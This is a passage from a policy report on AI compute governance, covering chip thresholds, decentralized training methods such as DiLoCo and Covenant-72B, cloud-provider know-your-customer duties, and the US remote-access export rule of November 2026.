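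Measured speed would make a poor legal limit, however, because it depends on software, which can improve after a sale, as it did for the unpopular chips in Alibaba's cluster. By contrast, exporters can calculate TPP from a specification sheet before they ship. The sensible course is to keep a simple measure for deciding which chips the rules cover and record more detail about those chips. GPUs and similar chips from five designers still supply the large majority of AI computing power, so the errors from using a simple measure are probably small for now.

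### What treaty proposals say about excluded chips

Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs) out of their analysis, and say further research must determine whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. This limits one of their more optimistic conclusions. They expect that inspectors could monitor known facilities even under a low threshold if the agreement excludes older and general-purpose chips without built-in security. Measuring power use and network traffic from outside the chip might allow an agreement to include these chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether that would work in every case.

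Of the eight sets of proposals compared, only one, a draft treaty, includes export controls on chips not made for AI. The treaty would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which match about 130 V100s or 110 RTX 3090s in total processing performance (TPP). Two other proposals would require licenses for hardware above 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s, equivalent to 800 or 8,000 V100s.

Scher and Thiergart adopt the US export definition for simplicity but warn that it may not last. If people could combine gaming GPUs for a large training run, a treaty would have a serious gap, and closing it could mean monitoring hardware in private homes. Cryptocurrency miners have shown that people will pool their machines if it pays. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large-scale attempt to gather consumer hardware.

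That seems plausible for a project using hundreds of thousands of cards, which would need many suppliers or participants. It is much less convincing for 110 cards, which one company could buy from ordinary shops and keep in one room.

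## Can training be spread over many small sites?

Most rules and proposals exempt small sites because one small site cannot train a leading model. The exemption would fail if many small sites could train one together. Since 2023, researchers have shown that machines in different cities or countries can train a single model over ordinary internet connections. But the largest such run of publicly documented size used about a thousandth of the computation used to train a leading 2025 model, and spreading the work wastes computing power.

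### Why ordinary training uses one site

Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and uses a different share of the data to calculate how the weights should change. This set of changes, called the gradient, is about as large as the model. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical. No group can begin the next cycle until the slowest one has finished.

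Chips training a model together exchange updates several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Data centers have special equipment for this. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put links between chips in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and links between servers at tens. A home internet connection is roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers.

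Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, and its training took about 235,000 updates. Each update would require an exchange of data lasting about eight days.

### Training with fewer exchanges

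The published alternatives let each site work alone for longer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site reports how far its weights have moved since the start.
4. The sites average these movements, update the shared model and start again.

If the sites train alone for *H* steps at a time, they communicate only one *H*th as often. This works because, as Avraham and colleagues point out, a model's weights change little from one step to the next, even though its gradients vary sharply, so a slightly outdated copy of the weights is still useful.

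*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) traces the idea to local SGD, which Stich introduced in 2019 and which averages the copies. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". DiLoCo treats the copies' average movement as a gradient and gives it momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. This produces better models than plain averaging. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) describes the ideal arrangement as one copy for each group of chips that sit together and have fast links.

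A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues. The sites still have to keep pace with one another, so one broken site can stop them all. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A coordinating program merges the work of whichever groups of chips are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. With eight groups, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones.

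They also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. The eight groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that can keep running with fewer chips after a failure. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a blog post about the work, Douillard (2026) reports that in a test on real hardware, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have.

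### The largest open runs

The amount of computation in a training run is roughly:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. The table applies this formula to four runs whose organizers published both numbers.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved groups, up to 14 sites at once |
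| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved groups |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, about 17 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold and trained independently for 20 minutes between exchanges. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so communication took only 5.5 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, it took 18 percent.

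Covenant-72B answered 67 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way and released in 2023, scored 66 percent. Meta's model did better on several other tests, but it was also trained on nearly twice as much text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the two models were trained on different data and Covenant's came from a newer collection. Large runs can also go badly. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24 percent on MMLU, about what one would get by guessing among four answers.

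Some developers have announced models with more parameters. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a 107-billion-parameter model over a slow network, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces a distributed run at the 100-billion-parameter scale. But a model with more parameters does not necessarily take more computation to train, since computation also depends on the number of training tokens. In March 2026, 0G Labs (2026), which developed DiLoCoX with China Mobile, called its model the largest decentralized one on record, citing only the parameter count. It also began retraining the model publicly and promised to release the weights at the end. In a comparison on its website, the company calls Covenant-72B a model and DiLoCoX a framework.

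Pluralis-8B is much smaller, but its participants used the hardware closest to the idle and consumer machines that rules tend to leave out. The run took 40 days and used 2.6 × 10^22 operations, about what 19 H100s would perform in that time at 40 percent utilization. Hundreds of volunteers thus contributed slightly more computing power than 16 H100s, the threshold at which one draft treaty would require registration.

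All of these runs used far less computation than frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest runs of this kind had used about 1,000 times less than xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch gave. The gap with today's leading models is probably wider, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and the computation used to train frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year.

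The legal thresholds are much closer. Covenant-72B used about one-twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI found that the largest internet-based training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, such a run would reach the EU threshold in about spring 2027.

Further growth in decentralized training depends on how much hardware people are willing to contribute. Epoch AI compares decentralized training projects with Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins. At its peak, Folding@home had enough computing power for about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, before any losses from spreading a training run across many sites. Epoch AI thinks that training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold in the coming years but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

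### Who is doing the spreading?

People use "distributed" and "decentralized" training to mean several different things. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reserves "distributed" for one organization that coordinates several sites, and "decentralized" for contributors who pool hardware without a central coordinator. A developer that splits a training run to avoid notice may use the same methods but poses a different problem from either.

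Companies already link their own large data centers. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across more than one data center, though neither company has published the distances. Companies link sites mainly because it is hard to obtain several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but predicts that companies will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

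Training across large sites is the only kind of multi-site training that anyone has shown to work at the frontier. It is also the easiest to oversee, because each site is large enough for satellites to find and a known company owns or rents it. However, it creates a problem for rules that apply to one building at a time. Under President Biden's executive order, a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites would not have had to report either cluster, because the threshold of about 100,000 applied to a single data center. The company would still have had to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

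Volunteer projects have so far operated in public. Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, showed on a website how many machines were training the model and roughly where they were. These projects also still have organizers a government could contact. Covenant-72B relied on a validator, a program that chose which contributions to use in each round, and Pluralis ran the service that admitted new machines.

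Kryś and colleagues worry that if later projects no longer need an organizer, nobody could order the training to stop. There might also be no one who could stop the finished model from being run. Such networks could also spread dangerous abilities more widely. But they could make AI less concentrated in a few companies and let people contribute private data without handing it over. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall.

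No developer is publicly known to have secretly trained a large model across many small sites. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reports. Splitting a large run would not make it legal under a rule like the EU's, which counts the operations used for the whole model. However, the authorities might have no large building, electricity connection or cloud order to notice. If the developer used several cloud companies, each would see only part of the run unless they shared information.

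### What spreading costs

The copies of a model drift apart while the sites train alone. Rahman compares this to two people walking down parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. The problem grows with the number of copies. From the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight wastes as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, the computation needed for a given quality would grow as:

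extra computation factor = 1.5^(log₈ *N*)

Here *N* is the number of sites. Training across 64 sites would take 2.25 times as much computation as training at one, and training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much.

This is a naive extrapolation, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and the true loss could be lower. The loss shrinks as models get larger, and Google found hardly any in tests with eight groups. *SPICE* (2026), published in November, limits the loss by having each machine exchange smaller parts of the model with more of the others.

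Memory is another constraint. In DiLoCo and most of its successors, every site must hold the whole model, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size. Anyone was allowed to join Covenant-72B's training, but few could afford the required minimum of eight Nvidia B200s per participant, which Macrocosmos says cost about $50 an hour.

Pluralis avoided this limit by dividing its model into seven stages and giving each machine only one. The machines had to pass intermediate results along the chain for every batch of data, so Pluralis compressed the results about 100-fold to make them manageable for a home connection. Avraham and colleagues report that the system processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

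Machines on the internet also come and go. Pluralis recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, or about one departure every hour and a half. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging, and that it recovered once the system removed the failing ones. Unreliable participants further reduce the computing power available for training. About 24 participants were submitting updates to Covenant-72B at any given time, but the system used updates from only about 17, partly to keep some participants in reserve and partly because it rejected work that looked poor or copied.

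These losses make scattered idle GPUs much less useful than the same number bought for training. Suppose 1,000 GPUs spread over 64 sites are idle 40 percent of the time. They supply the working time of 400 GPUs, but the loss from using 64 sites reduces this to the equivalent of about 180 in one place. The real number would be lower still, because some GPUs would have too little free memory and others would become busy before finishing anything useful. Someone would also have to persuade or pay the owners. Epoch AI accepts that much of the world's AI computing power may be idle for long periods, but thinks independent projects could gather only a fraction of it.

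Training on idle machines is much easier for a company that owns them all. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a daily cycle in which four times as many chips were available for half of a run's computation. The run finished in 62 percent of the normal time, almost exactly the best possible result. They also mixed two generations of Google's chips without a clear loss of quality. Such methods could therefore make a large cloud company's spare and older chips useful for training, although the company would know about it.

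Reinforcement learning, which improves a finished model by rewarding good answers, is easier to spread over many sites because the machines can generate answers separately. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether spreading out the training was the cause.

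### Can a run stay below every registration limit?

Rahman, who works at the same institute as Barnett, built a computer model of training spread over many small sites. It suggests that a developer could exceed existing and proposed training thresholds using only sites too small to require registration, though this would cost more than using one data center.

Rahman extrapolated the main efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters. Some of the modeled runs have models hundreds of times larger, or hundreds of times as many copies. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 operations. Covenant-72B, which appeared after the first version of Rahman's model, lost less from compression than Rahman had assumed, so some of the estimates may be too pessimistic about distributed training.

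Other assumptions in the model favor the hidden developer. One is that the developer has enough good training data, which may not exist for the largest runs. Another is that it can keep training for up to two years, though a long operation gives inspectors and informants more time to discover it.

A training run can also pass a threshold without producing a model as good as the threshold implies. Rahman estimates that the largest runs would produce much worse models than their operation counts suggest, because small sites would force the developer to train a model too small for the amount of computation. As with old hardware, the risk is therefore greater for a treaty with a low threshold than for a government monitoring the most advanced models. Kryś and colleagues similarly expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can apply any improvement in these methods to far more chips.

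### Which remedies would help?

Splitting a training run across sites makes the buildings harder to find, but it increases the number of chips the developer needs. Rahman therefore favors chip tracking, since a registry covering most of the world's chips would leave fewer for a hidden run. Scher and Thiergart put chip tracking ahead of searching for buildings, partly because distributed training can make many sites act as one. They thought a treaty might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

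Whistleblower programs should also work better against many sites than against one. Each site needs people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would reward people who report violations of chip export rules. Rahman would extend such rewards to reports of unauthorized training.

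The most specific proposal is to register clusters by memory as well as speed. Past and proposed limits for clusters count only operations per second, but the memory at a site determines how large a model it can hold. Rahman would require registration if a cluster exceeded either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden run at the EU's threshold by about half. It would also require more sites for a model of the same quality, giving informants and inspectors more chances to discover the run.

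The rule would affect few ordinary users, because research workstations and a standard server with eight H100s are well below the limit. But newer chips tend to have more memory. An H200 is as fast as an H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten H200s would have to be registered under the memory limit, whereas the speed limit alone would exempt up to 16. The rule would cover more small clusters over time unless somebody updated it.

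Rahman advises against capping internet speeds, which would burden everyone, and against monitoring internet traffic, which would probably catch very little. Scher and Thiergart see promise in limiting how much data can leave a group of AI chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently join a training run elsewhere. The two positions are compatible because Scher and Thiergart's limit would apply to declared chips that inspectors can visit, and would not affect sites that inspectors don't know about.

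The remedies are weaker against governments than against companies. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but not against states, whose staff may have no safe way to report abroad. Rahman rates no measure above "medium" against states, and chip tracking with location checks gets that rating.

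## What must cloud providers find out about their customers, and what can they see?

Developers can train models on rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Chinese companies that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips have rented them in Southeast Asia. A registry would list the chips' owner in these cases, but the compute provider may be the only party that knows who is paying to use them. For this reason, researchers have proposed making providers check their customers, and a US rule of November 2026 makes the sale of some chips depend on those checks.

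### A duty borrowed from banking

Banks must verify who their customers are, a duty called know your customer (KYC). In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government extend this duty to companies that rent out AI chips. They argued that this would be more precise than controlling chip sales. A chip maker cannot take back a chip it has sold, but a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time.

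*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, gave providers a larger role. They would protect models from theft, keep records, check what customers say about their work, and act against those who break the rules. Together, the two proposals would work roughly like this:

1. A customer asks for enough computing power to pass a threshold, and the provider verifies its identity.
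2. The provider records how many chips the customer uses and for how long.
3. If the total is large enough for a frontier training run, the provider checks what kind of work it is and reports it to the government.
4. If the customer breaks the rules, the government can order the provider to suspend the account.

Egan and Heim wanted government and industry to set the threshold together and keep adjusting it, so that the scheme would cover frontier developers but not most other customers.

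### What a provider sees

A provider already collects much of the information it would need, because it has to bill its customers and keep its machines running.

| What the provider has | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and identity documents | Which company opened the account | Who owns or directs that company |
| Payment records | Who pays, and usually from which country | Whether the payer is acting for someone else |
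| Chips and hours rented | The most computation the customer can have done | What the customer does at other providers |
| Network traffic | How much data moves between chips and to the internet | What the data contain |
| Power use and chip activity | How hard the chips work, and in what rhythm | Which model is running, and for what purpose |

How much a provider can see depends on what it rents out. If it runs the scheduler, as Alibaba does for its own departments, it can log every job. If a customer rents whole machines and installs its own software, the provider may see little more than power readings and traffic volumes. Contracts usually bar providers from reading customers' data. Some recent chips, including the H100, can also keep data encrypted while they process it, so even the machine's owner can't read it.

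### Chips times hours

The billing record is the most useful item because it sets an upper limit on the customer's computation:

maximum FLOP = chips × hours × 3,600 × top FLOP/s per chip

An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. The table shows the maximum for four rentals and a more realistic estimate that assumes 40 percent utilization.

| Rental | H100-hours | Maximum FLOP | FLOP at 40% utilization |
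|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s for 30 days | 72,000 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 760 H100s for a year | 6.7 million | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 H100s for 30 days | 7.2 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 H100s for 30 days | 72 million | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

A customer that has used fewer than about 2.8 million H100-hours on a provider's machines cannot have reached the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations there. If the customer trains with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, the limit falls to 1.4 million hours. The provider can check this without looking at customers' data, and the check rules out nearly all of them.

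A customer running 10^25 operations would also spend almost $20 million, which a provider is unlikely to overlook. This estimate assumes 40 percent utilization and the $50 an hour that participants in the Covenant-72B run paid for eight Nvidia B200s.

The calculation covers only one provider, so a customer that splits its work among several could stay under the limit at each. It also doesn't show what the largest customers are doing, because a company that runs a popular chatbot may rent as many chips as one training a new model.

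### Can a provider tell training from other work?

To tell those two customers apart, the provider has to infer the type of work from outside. Large training runs have a distinctive pattern, in which all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results at the same time. Calculating uses much more power than exchanging results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes the resulting power swings as large enough to endanger equipment on the electricity grid. Serving a model to the public produces different internet traffic, and demand rises and falls with the users' day.

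Experiments suggest that observers can use such signals to identify programs quite well, at least when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert measured the power use of one rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran standard scientific benchmarks. They recognized particular programs with precision and recall of up to 95 percent, meaning that, at best, about 95 percent of their identifications were right and they missed about 5 percent of the runs. But a cloud provider would have to recognize unfamiliar AI software running on thousands of chips.

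Suppose a method for detecting AI training did equally well, catching 95 percent of training runs and wrongly flagging 5 percent of everything else. If 1,000 customers rented enough chips to matter and 20 of them were training large models, the method would flag 19 of the 20 and 49 of the others. That error rate seems tolerable for a first check because the provider can ask the flagged customers, though that many false alarms would be a serious problem if each one required an inspection abroad.

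Training and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips are generating answers, which is inference, but California's law counts the work as training. The power swings may become harder to see too, because the engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia propose ways to smooth them to protect the grid. A customer could also disguise its work as something else, though this would probably slow the work down. There seems to be no published test of how well a provider could detect this at frontier scale.

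### American rules before November 2026

The US government first moved toward customer checks because of hacking, not AI. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers to attack American targets. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

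President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting the developers' reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before BIS finalized the proposal.

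The most detailed KYC plan came in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to do the following:

- They would verify the identity of each foreign customer and of the people who ultimately own it, and record names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses.
- They would certify every year that their identification program met the standard.
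- They would report within 15 days if they learned that a foreign customer was training a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

American customers were exempt, but providers would still have to check whether a customer was American. The department took comments until April 2024 and does not appear to have made the rule final since. The 2021 order still stands as a basis for the identity checks, but the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on training, has been revoked.

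The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required export licenses worldwide for advanced chips, with exemptions for close allies and small orders. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a special authorization for large data center companies. Qualifying companies could build in many countries without separate licenses if they reported to BIS and kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

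Renting computing power remained largely outside export law throughout this period. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It therefore seemed that a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such remote access a path of least resistance for restricted buyers.

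BIS began to close this route in January 2026, when it allowed case-by-case review of exports of chips like the H200 to China. The policy requires the recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The applicant must also list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to settle whether renting counts as an export. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud. The Senate version, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties, including Tom Cotton and Ron Wyden, according to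 Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

The bill then stalled in the Senate. It had been there for more than ten months when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reported that about 31 days remained before the Senate was due to adjourn. Bills that do not pass before a Congress ends have to start again in the next one. Other Senate proposals would have the Commerce Department track AI chips or let Congress review licenses for sales to China.

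### The rule of November 2026

BIS acted without the new law. The January policy required checks on remote users only for exports to China and Macau, but the November interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, extends such checks to data centers in any foreign country.

The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it, which BIS confirms was November 19. BIS (2026) dated its announcement November 15, and the text went on public display the next day. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* incorrectly reported that the rule took effect immediately. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change the rule afterward.

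#### What triggers a license

An exporter needs a license if it knows that covered chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP). These companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The requirement applies to data centers in any foreign country, and BIS decides on applications case by case.

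National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit into hardware:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Four of Nvidia's current 72-chip racks are enough to reach the limit. The limit counts only the computing power that the covered companies can use, so a data center with 50,000 H100s would not need a license to rent 500 of them to a Chinese customer. The total includes the computing power available to all such customers. It also combines "linked data centers", which share work over a network as if they were one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among connected buildings.

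A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. At 40 percent utilization, it would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive each year without a license. The cluster would draw under one megawatt, so neither satellites nor power records would reveal it, and neither could show who was renting it. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on what providers know and pass on.

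#### What counts as "knowledge"

In export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable. BIS expects an exporter to obtain the data center's own KYC records and to be able to show them to the government, so the exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. Those records should cover whether a person or company from a covered country owns or controls any of the data center's customers, directly or indirectly. National Law Review describes this as due diligence two layers deep, since a chip seller must know its customer's customers.

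If a data center cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the exporter knew, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This is probably the most effective part of the rule, because providers outside the United States want to keep receiving Nvidia's chips even if they don't care what BIS thinks of them.

The rule also covers customers who work for someone else. Holland & Knight point out that an exporter needs a license if it has reason to know that a data center serves a customer from, say, Singapore who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A provider may be unable to find this out, because neither the identity documents nor the power readings show what a customer's business is.

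One exemption waives the license requirement if the covered companies use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. But a provider that rents out whole machines can't easily tell whether a cluster is training a recommender or a chatbot, so it will mostly have to rely on what the customer says.

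#### Chips already installed

If a data center starts to provide access above the limit after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its own license, and the data center's owner or operator must apply for it. This applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, according to WilmerHale, and there is no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

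Data centers that already served covered companies above the limit have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license, or until February 17, 2027, by a simple count. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a license would lift.

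Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now also holds that this rule always covered data centers where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Many providers had reason to think they were acting legally, given the advice of 2009 and 2014.

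#### Five countries and monthly reports

The rule separately requires a license for any covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion through these countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a new destination requiring a license, with an exception for preapproved companies.

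Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, due on the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, the reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

Such reports would give BIS a running total of American companies' chips in the five countries, which it previously lacked. But the list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could not use it to track a particular chip. It also lacks a regular account of who rents the chips after they arrive.

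#### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control the renting of chips. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS's authority for parts of the rule is unclear. The conditions on shipping chips look safer from legal challenge than the rest, because export law plainly lets BIS restrict a shipment based on its end use. Requiring a foreign company to get a license when it merely changes the customers for chips it already has is closer to regulating a service. If a court struck that part down, BIS could still deny the company new chips.

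### Nvidia's limit on rentals to Chinese companies

Nvidia introduced its own restriction shortly before the rule. The Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud partners worldwide to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, the instruction was verbal and applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Nvidia also made Fleet Intelligence, its tracking system, a condition of partner status for providers in Southeast Asia.

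It is unclear what the 51 percent refers to. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a share of revenue, which differs from the share of computing power if some customers pay more per chip. One source told CNBC that a provider had proposed charging the Chinese AI company Moonshot 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

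Nvidia's limit would keep Chinese customers just under half of a provider's business, below the 50 percent test that BIS reads into its 2023 rule. A provider with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the new threshold for a license.

Recent deals show how much business the license requirement could affect. Tom's Hardware reported that Tencent had agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asian data centers, and that Moonshot had discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell GPUs in Europe. If Moonshot's GPUs are B200s, a cluster of 8,000 would have 24 times the TPP that triggers a license. Both arrangements would apparently need BIS's approval.

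### Who falls outside the checks?

The largest gap is in the United States. National Law Review notes that the November rule does not apply to chips installed there, because they have not been exported. Epoch AI estimates that the country has received most of the AI computing power sold since 2022. The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers, and the Remote Access Security Act might give BIS the power to cover them. For now, a malicious customer from abroad may face stricter questions from a provider in Malaysia than from one in the United States, although American sanctions still bar providers from serving people and companies on the sanctions lists.

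Resellers make it harder to identify the real user. A neocloud may rent its chips to a larger cloud company, which sells access to a software firm, which works for a client of its own. The first provider's records show only the next company. Both the 2024 proposal and the November rule formally cover indirect customers, but each extra company may not ask who the user is, or may not tell the truth. The servers that Aivres exported to Southeast Asia ultimately served ByteDance and Alibaba, and Megaspeed's disputed ownership shows that a provider's owners can also be hard to establish.

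The US can regulate foreign providers only while they use chips that US law covers. BIS applies its rule to American chips even inside foreign-made servers, and its wider controls cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Together, these cover most of the world's AI hardware at present, but not older chips such as the V100. BIS also has little practical power over a Chinese cloud company that runs on Huawei's chips.

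Peer-to-peer markets have no obvious party to carry out the checks. On websites such as Vast.ai, people and small companies rent out their GPUs to strangers. The Akash network is similar, but it uses cryptocurrency payments and no single company controls it. Someone renting out four gaming cards can't realistically investigate a customer's shareholders, so any workable duty to check customers would have to fall on the marketplace. The danger is limited for now because scattered machines are inefficient for training large models, as the Pluralis run showed.

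KYC also does not cover users who own their chips. Google and Meta train models on their own hardware, and a government that builds a secret cluster will not rent it. Only a reporting duty on owners or developers could cover such cases. The 2023 order included one, and its revocation left the United States without a general duty to report large clusters.

### Are there similar duties elsewhere?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and China do not appear to have a rule like the American one. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on model developers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training has reached, or will reach, 10^25 operations, but its cloud provider does not have to report anything. EU law also requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. These reports could help officials find sites,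 but they do not identify customers.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 would bring large data centers under cybersecurity regulation. They would have to protect their services and report incidents, but not identify who rents AI chips.

China comes closest to requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. Its cybersecurity law requires companies to collect users' real names for many online services, and the large Chinese clouds verify identity before opening an account. These checks are meant for policing the internet, and no Chinese rule seems to tie them to an amount of training computation. They would still give Beijing a good starting point if it ever wanted such a rule, or agreed to one in a treaty.

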